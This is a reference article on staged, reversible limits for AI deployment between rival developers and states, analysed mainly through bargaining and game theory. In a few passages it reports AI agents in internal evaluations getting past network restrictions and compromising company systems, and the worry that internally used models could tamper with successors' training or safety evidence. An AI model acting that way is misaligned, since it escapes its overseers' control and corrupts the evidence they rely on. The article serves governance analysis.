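# Staged, reversible deployment limits for AI systems under mutual distrust

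## What are staged, reversible limits on AI deployment, and who would have to agree to them?

A staged, reversible limit on AI deployment is a rule under which a developer puts an AI system to use in steps, checks it before each step, and pulls it back if something goes wrong. A company can adopt such a rule on its own. An agreement is harder, because each company or government accepts the limit on the understanding that its rivals will too, and each has reason to doubt that they will. If rivals don't comply, a company that holds a model back for three months loses that time in the market, and a government that restrains its own industry may give another state the advantage.

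The problem became a public debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call on the industry to slow down. Two rival heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, quickly endorsed the idea. Their endorsements did not settle what a developer would hold back, from whom, or how others could tell whether it had done so.

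### Deployment, stages and rollback

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether inside the company that built it, with selected partners or with the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. Internal use can itself do serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, describes the worry that systems in heavy use inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

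Staged deployment widens the use of a system step by step, with a check before each step. Rollback returns a deployed system to an earlier stage or withdraws it. Both practices come from software engineering, where a "canary" release sends a new version to a small share of users first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes both for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In its account, exposure grows gradually, and only while the agent passes automated tests. A rollback is triggered by warning signs fixed in advance, such as a leak of private data or an odd pattern of tool use.

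A stage can also come before any real exposure. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) sets out a seven-stage process, with robots as its test case. The new version first runs alongside the old one, receiving the same live inputs but controlling nothing, while engineers measure how far the two versions diverge. After the switch, the new version stays provisional, and monitoring leads to one of four responses: continue, restrict, escalate to a human, or, as the strongest response, roll back.

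Governments have begun to take an interest in the same mechanisms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, includes arrangements for suspension, withdrawal, rollback or human takeover among its indicators. Software practice cannot show how to handle rivals, however, because an engineer who rolls back an update has no rival waiting to profit from it.

### A ladder with four steps

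In a hypothetical example, a developer has a new model and a service with 100 million users. It will widen access in four steps, starting with internal use, then twenty vetted partners, then one per cent of users, and finally everyone. The thresholds below are also invented.

| Step | Check before the step | Trigger for rollback | Who decides to take the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Tests for dangerous capabilities; proof that the company logs everything the model does | The model gets round an access restriction or conceals an action | Safety officer |
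| Twenty vetted partners | Thirty days of internal use without a serious incident | A partner finds a repeatable way past the safeguards | Safety officer |
| One per cent of users | Two weeks in which outside testers try to break the safeguards and fail | Dangerous answers exceed a rate fixed in advance | Chief executive |
| Everyone | Sixty days at one per cent with that rate under its limit | The same rate, or confirmed serious harm to anyone | Chief executive, with the board's consent |

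The safety officer can approve the first two steps alone. The last two need the chief executive's approval, and the final step also needs the board's. The safety officer can order a rollback from any step without asking anyone.

The one-per-cent step can expose a fault that the partners miss, before the model reaches everyone. Suppose the fault harms one user in 100,000. If the twenty partners have fifty people each on the system, a thousand people use it, and the chance that at least one of them meets the fault is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about one per cent, so the partners will almost certainly miss it. Among the million users at the next step, about ten will meet it, and the chance that nobody does is below one in 20,000. If the developer then notices the fault and rolls back, about ten people will have been harmed, compared with about a thousand in a full launch. This holds only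 if the million users resemble everyone else. They won't if an attacker waits for the full launch, so stages are less effective at catching deliberate attacks than accidental faults.

Other parties relying on the ladder need a rule for model changes, because developers change their models constantly and a model that passed the check at one per cent may be different a week later. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats any version that changes during the canary stage as a new candidate that must start again, unless a separately justified procedure covers the change. Without such a rule, a developer could pass every stage with a mild model and then swap in a stronger one. The paper also lets a stage limit a system's permissions and workload, as well as how many people it reaches. Limits on permissions and workload may matter more for an agent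 that can spend money or change files.

The last column is there because a rollback will not happen if nobody has the authority to order it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) count an AI system as under control only if there are people able to notice when something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did. Those people must also stand to lose something if they fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person where companies tend to offer a committee, and they discount any power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested. Existing arrangements meet part of this standard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment plans. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument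 that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway. All of these decision-makers belong to the company or its own governance.

### Limits on deployment and limits on training

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A limit on deployment restricts who may use an existing model and for what, while a limit on training restricts which models are created.

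Proposals for international agreements include limits on deployment and limits on development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give an example of a deployment limit, a rule that powerful models go into wide use only after someone has evaluated their risks to international security and found them manageable. The ladder's upper steps are a version of this rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting development instead, with a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but leave people free to use current AI.

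The public proposals of 2026 fall between these. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and asked for enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm that it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again rejected a pause but proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Musk's suggestion was the narrowest. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

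Musk's version is the easiest to accept but would reassure a rival least, because a developer that keeps its best model off the market can still use it in-house to design the next one. If the advantage comes from that, monitoring public launches would miss it, so the ladder starts with internal use. That is still too late for some dangers. Between May and July 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not yet put those agents to work for anyone, so even a strict deployment limit would not have applied to them unless it also covered testing.

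### Two things that "reversible" can mean

A developer can undo a deployment. In the example, the safety officer withdraws the model from a million users and leaves it with the twenty partners. This kind of reversibility limits harm, but never completely. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out that restoring the old version does not recall an email or a payment that the new version has already sent.

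A party can also lift a limit. Suppose the developer has promised to stay at one per cent until its competitor completes the same check, but the competitor launches to everyone first. If the promise includes an exit for that case, the developer may launch to everyone too. This reversibility makes agreeing less risky for the developer, since the worst outcome is a delay rather than a permanent handicap.

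Either a deployment or the limit on it can be reversible without the other. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw that model, even if it is free to drop its limits on the next one. A law might forbid a company to restore a service that engineers could switch on or off in a minute. Someone who calls a proposal "reversible" may mean that the company can withdraw the model, which reassures the public, or that it can get out of its promise, which reassures the company's board.

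An exit also makes a limit easier to abandon. Anthropic, for example, has committed in writing to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay ends when Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor or government relying on this promise would therefore depend on Anthropic's judgment of its own lead, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions for a delay are met.

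The company's earlier promise had no such condition. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic replaced that version in stages and rewrote the policy in February 2026. So an unconditional limit may not last longer than a conditional one, and with a conditional limit the other side at least knows in advance what would end it.

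### Who would have to agree, and what each side fears

Developers would first need agreement from one another. Each company can slow only its own work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, and one that stops alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full safety standard regardless of what others do, arguing that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Some forms of coordination are also "legally challenging", in Amodei's words, and need government support. Six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could help enforce staged limits,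 but they don't commit the firms to wait, and no Chinese developer is among the signatories.

Developers and states distrust each other for different reasons. Officials may suspect that a company hides dangers, or that it calls for caution because caution would suit its business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but observes that Amodei's company was winning it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, when he proposed new rules for everyone. Officials have some cause for doubt, since Baker and colleagues cite reports of AI companies that fell short of safety commitments, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed out products. Companies have reason to be wary of inspection, which can expose trade secrets, slow research and concentrate information and power in the inspectors' hands. Baker and colleagues treat these as real drawbacks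 that a checking system must guard against. A company may also fear that its government will restrict it but not its foreign competitors.

The United States and China each fear that the other would exploit a slowdown, as Wagman (2026) explains in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. If American companies slow down and China does not, Washington gives up a strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers while believing that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has every reason to break the agreement. Each side also suspects the offer itself. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's development. The newspaper's reading had some basis. According to The Indian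 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he also supported restrictions on chip sales to China, which made the call hard to see as neutral. The two governments still kept talking, and that same month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

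These relationships depend on each other. An American company may refuse a limit because the US government cannot bind a Chinese company to it. Wagman suspects that whether arrangements within and between companies can hold may depend on the agreement between states, which is by far the hardest to reach.

### The rival AI deployment problem

Writers on AI governance call the underlying situation the "rival AI deployment problem". In its original form, one actor has strong evidence, with a probability above 75 per cent, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears that this would harm its own values or interests. The first actor can respond in three ways.

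A state whose rival is preparing to deploy an AI system can accept the deployment, which avoids a conflict but leaves the rival to decide alone how careful to be and what the system is for. It can seek an agreement before deployment on the safety tests the system must pass and the uses to which the rival may put it. Or it can threaten sanctions, sabotage or, in the extreme case, military strikes. Such coercion needs nobody's consent, but against a determined state it is more likely to delay a programme than to end it, and it may start a war. The original argument tentatively favours prior agreement as the least bad choice. The weakness of such an agreement is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain from breaking it.

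The scenario is deliberately simplified. It assumes that states run the projects, that one decisive system arrives suddenly, and that each side knows how far along the other is. In 2026, companies run the projects and release models every few months, and they often have to guess what their rivals are using internally. The choices also depend on who is involved. A company has few lawful ways to coerce a competitor, but a state can coerce a company on its own territory by passing a law. Coercion between two nuclear powers is the response everyone has most reason to avoid, so the quality of a possible agreement matters most between them, even though that is also where an agreement is hardest to get.

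Staged, reversible limits change what that agreement has to contain. In the original problem, the parties must settle everything before deployment happens all at once, after which the stronger side may no longer need to keep its word. With staged limits, they can agree on one step at a time, so each side risks less on any one promise. One side must still take the first step without knowing what the other will do.

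One remedy is to build trust, in the narrow sense that each party comes to think the other is more likely to keep its side of the agreement. Another is to change what the parties want, so that they care less about winning the race or more about its dangers. The last is to bring in a guarantor, a third party that checks compliance, enforces the agreement, or does both.

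## Why might parties that would all gain from limits fail to agree on them?

Doubt about the other side can prevent an agreement, but parties that know everything about each other can also fail to agree. Fearon (1995) drew this distinction for wars in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides lose something in every war, so there should be a settlement that both would have preferred, and Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it.

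A race to deploy AI poses the same puzzle. Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. If they race, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole market and B has a 40 per cent chance, and racing costs each of them 10 in rushed work and accidents. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from the race, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better than racing under any division that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

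### Hidden information and empty promises

One reason the parties may miss such a division is that each has hidden information about its own strength and determination, and can gain by misstating it. B may announce that it would rather race than accept less than 45. B has reason to say this whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from it. If B's unreleased model is strong enough to make the claim true and A offers only 35, they race.

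Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Proving a claim can also give away an advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew their forces were better than Russia believed, but they could not explain how they meant to win without spoiling the plan. Similarly, a developer that proves how capable its unreleased model is may teach a rival how to build one.

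The other reason is the commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Even though they understand each other perfectly, neither can believe the other's promise without a sheriff to enforce it. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because whoever is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate.

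When hidden information prevents agreement, the parties need evidence, which can come from inspection or costly signals. A commitment problem requires making it less rewarding to break the agreement. A guarantor can punish a breach, or the stronger party can give up some of the strength that makes a breach pay. If each side gains by striking first, as the gunslingers do, inspection helps only if its findings arrive before an attack.

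### A game that trust can solve, and one that it can't

In a simple version of the problem, A and B each choose between limiting deployment and deploying freely. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and T is the payoff to a party that deploys freely while the other limits deployment.

| | B limits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A deploys** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both parties prefer 3 each to 1 each, so both would gain from a limit that held. Let p be A's trust, the probability it assigns to B keeping the limit. A's expected payoffs are:

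- from limiting: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- from deploying: T × p + 1 × (1 − p)

If T is 4, deploying is worth 4p + 1 − p = 3p + 1, which is 1 more than limiting whatever the value of p. A therefore deploys even when it is certain that B will hold back. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust would not solve it.

Now suppose that T is 2, because a unilateral race is itself dangerous. Deploying is then worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Limiting is at least as good when 3p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 1/2. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

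A fairly small risk of catastrophe can lower T from 4 to 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race that ends when one player deploys. The winner's payoff is the prize times the chance that the system behaves as intended, minus the loss from a catastrophe times the chance that it does not, minus the cost of building the system. Ignoring the building cost, with a prize of 4, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a loss of 16, deploying alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. For values of T between 2 and 4, the trust that A needs is 1/(4 − T), which is two thirds when T is 2.5 and complete certainty when T is 3.

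Talking may not be enough to solve an assurance game, although Fearon thought two states could easily solve one that way. Even a party that means to deploy would promise restraint, because it gets 2 if the other holds back and only 1 if the other deploys. A may also be unsure which game B is playing. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's T is 4, its trust in B cannot exceed 40 per cent. A will then deploy, even though it would gladly have kept a limit with a partner like itself.

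### Which game is the race to superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They accept, for the sake of argument, the main premise of those who want the United States to race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and then examine what else that premise would imply.

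If an American project could gain a decisive lead, other nuclear powers will see it as a threat to their survival and may attack its data centres before it finishes. Gaining that lead also requires very fast progress, which leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the project succeeds, the few people in charge of it would hold enough power to overturn democracy at home. So a state that races alone still runs grave risks, and would prefer that nobody raced.

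In the paper's illustrative example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, the printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intention clear.) If p is the probability that the other state shows restraint, restraint is the best choice when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so a p of only one ninth is enough. This fits the paper's claim that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

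In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. To hold back, it would have to put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent, so its trust that China will hold back would have to be above 90 per cent. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much the dangers of war and domestic tyranny add to the 10 per cent risk of losing control.

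People who see a prisoner's dilemma think the danger is too small, or the prize too large, for this argument to work. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, rejected a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (recounted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a path to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. On this view, if China will continue anyway, an American halt only gives China the lead.

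*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) identifies when competition to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear a loss c from the added risk. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If c is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is above 24, mutual caution can hold, but the payoffs imply that each country must see at least a 24/c probability that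 its rival will stay cautious. If c is 48, that probability is one half.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on these numbers. In practice each government acts on its own estimate of c, which nobody can measure in advance, and the two estimates may differ.

The countries may also start from different positions. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state leads, and find an outcome that does not arise in the symmetrical games. The leader prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, but the laggard races because it sees a careful leader as its chance to overtake. With other parameter values, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. Roussel and colleagues judge the room for a halt to be small at present, but growing as more people come to fear a loss of control.

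It can be hard for parties to see that they would all gain from limits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, while two careful players earn 1 each. Judged one round at a time, a limit would hurt both. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two careful players can expect a total of 59 each, while two careless players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better by being careful once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. A company that considers each release separately may never add up these risks.

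The argument that parties are in an assurance game is most convincing for systems that could upset the military balance or escape control, because a party that races alone endangers itself. It is weaker for an ordinary product launch, where deploying alone mostly brings in customers. The same two companies could be in an assurance game over AI that builds its own successors and in a prisoner's dilemma over next month's product release.

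### When the stronger side cannot promise enough

Both games treat the choice as happening at a single moment. But deployment can change what the parties can do to each other afterwards, and then a deal can fail even if nobody hides anything. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment problems for this reason. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed more generally that large, rapid power shifts can make bargaining break down.

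Suppose a laggard can secure 40 by contesting its rival's lead now, but only 10 after the rival has deployed fully. A company might contest the lead by rushing out its own system, and a state might use sabotage. The rival would like to pay the laggard not to do this, but it can pay at most 20 now, since most of the gains from deployment lie in the future. It can promise any sum for later, but once it has deployed, it has no reason to pay more than the 10 that the laggard could get anyway. The best offer the laggard can believe is therefore 20 + 10 = 30, which is less than 40, so the two reach no deal.

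Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a contest would destroy 20 of it, leaving 40 for each side. Both sides know that an even split without a contest would give them 50 each. But to deliver that split, the rival would have to transfer 20 now and 30 after deployment, when nothing could make it transfer more than 10. The other side can therefore count on only 30 from the deal, which is less than the 40 it would get from a contest.

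Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the parties save by not fighting. Here the rival could secure 40 before deployment. Afterwards it can keep 70 of the 80 that remain, so the shift is 30, while avoiding a fight saves only 20.

Better information would not make this deal work, and it sometimes makes conflict more likely. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, which made concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler while his aims were unclear. It decided to fight as it grew more certain that no concession it was willing to make would be enough. The deal can also fail even if the laggard expects no attack. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

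The arithmetic also suggests three possible remedies. The rival could divide the shift into steps small enough that it could compensate the laggard for each in turn. It could share some of its new strength, for example by giving the laggard access to the system. If that raised what the laggard could secure later from 10 to 20, the offer would just reach 40. Alternatively, a guarantor could enforce the later payment.

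A laggard may fully believe its rival's current leaders and still doubt the people who will decide after deployment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) attributes this doubt to a "type shift" that occurs in addition to the power shift. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they hold overwhelming power.

### How this plays out between developers and states

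Between developers, the reward for deploying alone is often large and immediate, which pushes them towards a prisoner's dilemma. Bharath Reddy notes in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express, 2026) that even laboratories that recognise the risks face this pressure. Shifts in power are milder here as long as a laggard can catch up within months, but they would become severe if a leader could use its best system to build the next one and its lead kept growing. Two American developers have courts that could hold them to a contract, if competition law allowed them to sign one, but an American and a Chinese developer have no court that both would trust.

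A developer and a state are in unequal positions. A government can change the payoffs by law, and a penalty of 2 for deploying alone would reduce T from 4 to 2. Powell's problem remains, however, and the government may end up in the laggard's place. It can easily forbid a system before release. Once hospitals, offices and the armed forces rely on that system, withdrawing it would hurt the government's own voters, and the government has little reason to rely on the company's earlier promise to accept tighter rules later. The company faces a similar problem. If it opens its laboratories in return for a promise of light regulation, it cannot take back what officials have learned, and the next government may not honour the promise.

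States have no higher authority to enforce agreements between them, and they fear the largest shift in power. Patell and Guest warn that a government might risk war if it believed, even wrongly, that American AI would soon threaten its country's survival. The independence of AI companies from government does not necessarily calm this fear. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing may therefore see an American company's launch as a move by Washington, but it has less reason to see a company's restraint that way, because Washington could still push ahead through another company.

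### What the models leave out

Both models have two players, but six firms signed the September accord with President Trump, so each depends on five others. Suppose they decide independently and one defector is enough to spoil a limit. If a firm is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will comply, the chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. At 80 per cent, it falls to 33 per cent. To reach the assurance game's threshold of one half, a firm would need to be about 87 per cent sure of each of the others. This calculation overstates the difficulty if the defector is too small to matter, but it leaves out every developer that never signed.

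The models also treat each government or company as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption in a variant where the people in power gain personally from conflict. If a deal is worth 50 to a country, and a contest offers an even chance of 80 or nothing, worth 40 on average, the country should take the deal. Its leader, however, receives 80 per cent of whatever the country gets while in office and 20 per cent after losing office. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of staying in office after a deal and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, the deal is worth 22 to the leader and the contest 29.6. A chief executive whose job depends on the next launch may face a similar choice.

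The largest gap is uncertainty about whether AI would give anyone a decisive advantage. Fearon himself doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. If he is correct, a laggard with nuclear weapons keeps much of its bargaining power after its rival deploys. With 25 in place of 10 in Powell's example, the rival can credibly offer 20 + 25 = 45, which is enough for a deal.

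But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, notes that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible. Doubt can also make leaders more cautious. Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range of cases in which states prefer to pause. Doubt about a decisive advantage complicates the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*, because it makes the power shift less frightening but also weakens the reason to think that a state racing alone endangers itself.

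## When does moving in stages make cooperation easier?

Two parties that don't trust each other to keep one large promise may still be able to exchange a series of small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Either might give first and then see the other back out, so neither starts. If they split their gifts into many small contributions, each can stop if the other does, so neither ever has to risk more than one contribution.

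Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose each donor values every dollar that reaches the Red Cross, whoever gave it, at 60 cents. When both give a dollar, each is 20 cents better off (2 × 0.60 − 1). Withholding a dollar saves a donor 40 cents. In a single exchange of a million dollars, cheating saves $400,000 and has no later cost. In the first of a hundred exchanges of $10,000, cheating saves only $4,000, but it ends the other 99 exchanges, which would have been worth $2,000 each to the cheat, or $198,000 in all.

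Schelling also saw small bargains as practice. Two sides facing a major issue may first look for minor ones to settle, so that each can show it understands the long-term value of good faith.

### Four steps instead of one

Dividing a deployment into steps can also make possible the deal that a power shift prevented. In that example, the laggard could secure 40 by contesting its rival's lead now but only 10 after full deployment, and the rival could pay at most 20 up front. Suppose the rival instead deploys in four equal steps. At each step, the laggard loses 7.5 in bargaining power and the rival pays it 7.5.

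| Step | Laggard could secure before the step | Laggard could secure after the step | Total paid so far | Paid so far plus what it could still secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The laggard is never worse off than if it had contested at the start, and a slightly larger payment would make it better off. The rival keeps 60 of the undamaged prize of 100, compared with 40 after a contest. The rival pays 30 in total, more than it could have raised at the start, because the gains from each step help pay for the next.

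Two steps of 15 would also work, since the rival can pay up to 20 at a time. But suppose the first of the four steps goes as planned, and then the model turns out to be able to design its own successor, so the whole remaining shift happens in the second step. The laggard can secure 32.5 before that step and 10 after it. Even with a payment of 20 it would end up with 30, so it does better to contest, and the original failure recurs one step later.

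Each stage must add only a little power, and limiting the number of new users doesn't guarantee that. If most of a developer's advantage comes from using a model in-house, the developer gains most of it at the first stage, when internal use begins, even if public access then widens very gradually.

### The condition at every stage

A party has reason to keep an agreement at a given stage if cheating would gain it no more than it would lose later:

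gain from cheating now ≤ δ × (value of continuing − value after a breakdown)

Both values on the right cover the next stage and all later ones. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the party gives to the next stage relative to the present one. It is lower if the party is impatient or if there may be no next stage.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a party that deployed alone got 4, mutual limits gave each side 3, and a race gave each side 1. A party that cheats therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later stage. If the stages go on indefinitely, that loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so the condition holds whenever δ is at least one third. If the parties value the next stage at 90 per cent of this one, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it never comes, δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the limit can hold. If deploying alone were worth 10 instead of 4, δ would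 have to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78, and the limit would fail.

Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game, where trust can help. But racing at every stage is also stable, so the parties have to expect the better outcome before they can reach it.

### The problem of a known last stage

The condition cannot hold at the last stage of a prisoner's dilemma, because nothing comes afterwards. In the hundredth Red Cross exchange, a donor who cheats saves $4,000 and loses no future cooperation. Both donors can foresee that they will cheat then, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the ninety-ninth exchange and cheat there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, so neither donor ever cooperates.

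The four-step deal unravels in the same way if the rival pays after each step instead of during it. Once the rival has fully deployed, it has no reason to make the last payment. The laggard foresees this and will contest before the fourth step whatever happens, so the rival gains nothing by paying for the third. If the rival pays before each step, the laggard can take the money and contest anyway. Making each payment at the same moment as the step avoids both problems. The rival might do this by giving the laggard access to the system as each step begins, if that access is valuable enough.

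An agreement is also safer if nobody knows which stage is the last. Developers release models every few months, so when one series of stages ends, another usually begins. This protection disappears if a developer believes its next system will put it permanently ahead, because for that developer the current stage is the last.

Doubt about the other side can make cooperation easier. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested a theory that even a selfish player may cooperate early on if its opponent is unsure what sort of player it is, because a good reputation is useful while stages remain. They found that the theory predicted behaviour well. But it also implies that some early cooperation comes from players who intend to stop cooperating later.

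If the parties are in an assurance game, cooperation may not unravel. When deploying alone has a payoff of only 2, each side prefers to keep the limit even at the last stage, as long as it expects the other to keep it too.

People don't follow the logic of unravelling as strictly as the theory requires. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reviews more than half a century of experiments and reports a new one. Changing the set-up of the game significantly changed how much people cooperated at first, although the theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games. The earlier experiments had not settled whether cooperation declines as players gain experience.

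### Starting small with an unknown partner

A party often doesn't know whether the other side would ever keep an agreement. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Joel Watson studied partners who set the stakes together and then each decide, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. Each partner is either a "good" type, who can gain from lasting cooperation, or a "bad" type, who will betray sooner or later. If the stakes start low and grow, two good types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

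Moving in stages makes cooperation easier when the stakes rise slowly. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain why with the example of a manager and a new employee who may be inclined to shirk. An employee who is inclined to shirk and expects important projects soon will work hard at first, then shirk when there is more to gain. If responsibility grows slowly, that employee has little reason to wait and shirks early, when the damage is small.

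In a simplified version of their model, an employee who cooperates at stake α earns α in that period, while one who betrays earns α times x and ends the relationship. If δ is 0.9, cooperating for ever at full stakes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 per unit of stake, so anyone with an x above 10 is a bad type. An employee whose x is 20 earns 2 by betraying at a stake of 0.1. If the stake will double in the next period, cooperating now and betraying then earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.7, so the employee cooperates for now. If the stake will rise by only 5 per cent, waiting earns 1.99, and the employee betrays at once.

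Waiting becomes worthwhile for this employee if the stake grows by more than about 5.6 per cent a period. At that rate, going from 1 per cent of full stakes to 100 per cent takes more than 80 periods. The four-step ladder at the start of this reference went from about a thousand users to a million and then to 100 million. The number of users is only a rough measure of what a breach would be worth, but increases that large would give a company that intends to break its word a strong reason to wait, so the ladder would be poor at exposing it.

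States often proceed in phases for a similar reason. Treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, for example, rarely settle everything at once, according to a grant summary on the database Grantome. A country that carried out its side of a huge agreement could face disaster if the other side cheated.

### Cooperation that nobody can take back

Some forms of cooperation are harder to reverse than others. A developer can end a launch delay, but it cannot take back a safety method it has shown to a rival, and a state that has destroyed weapons may struggle to rebuild them. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) examines what happens when two parties can increase their cooperation but never reduce it.

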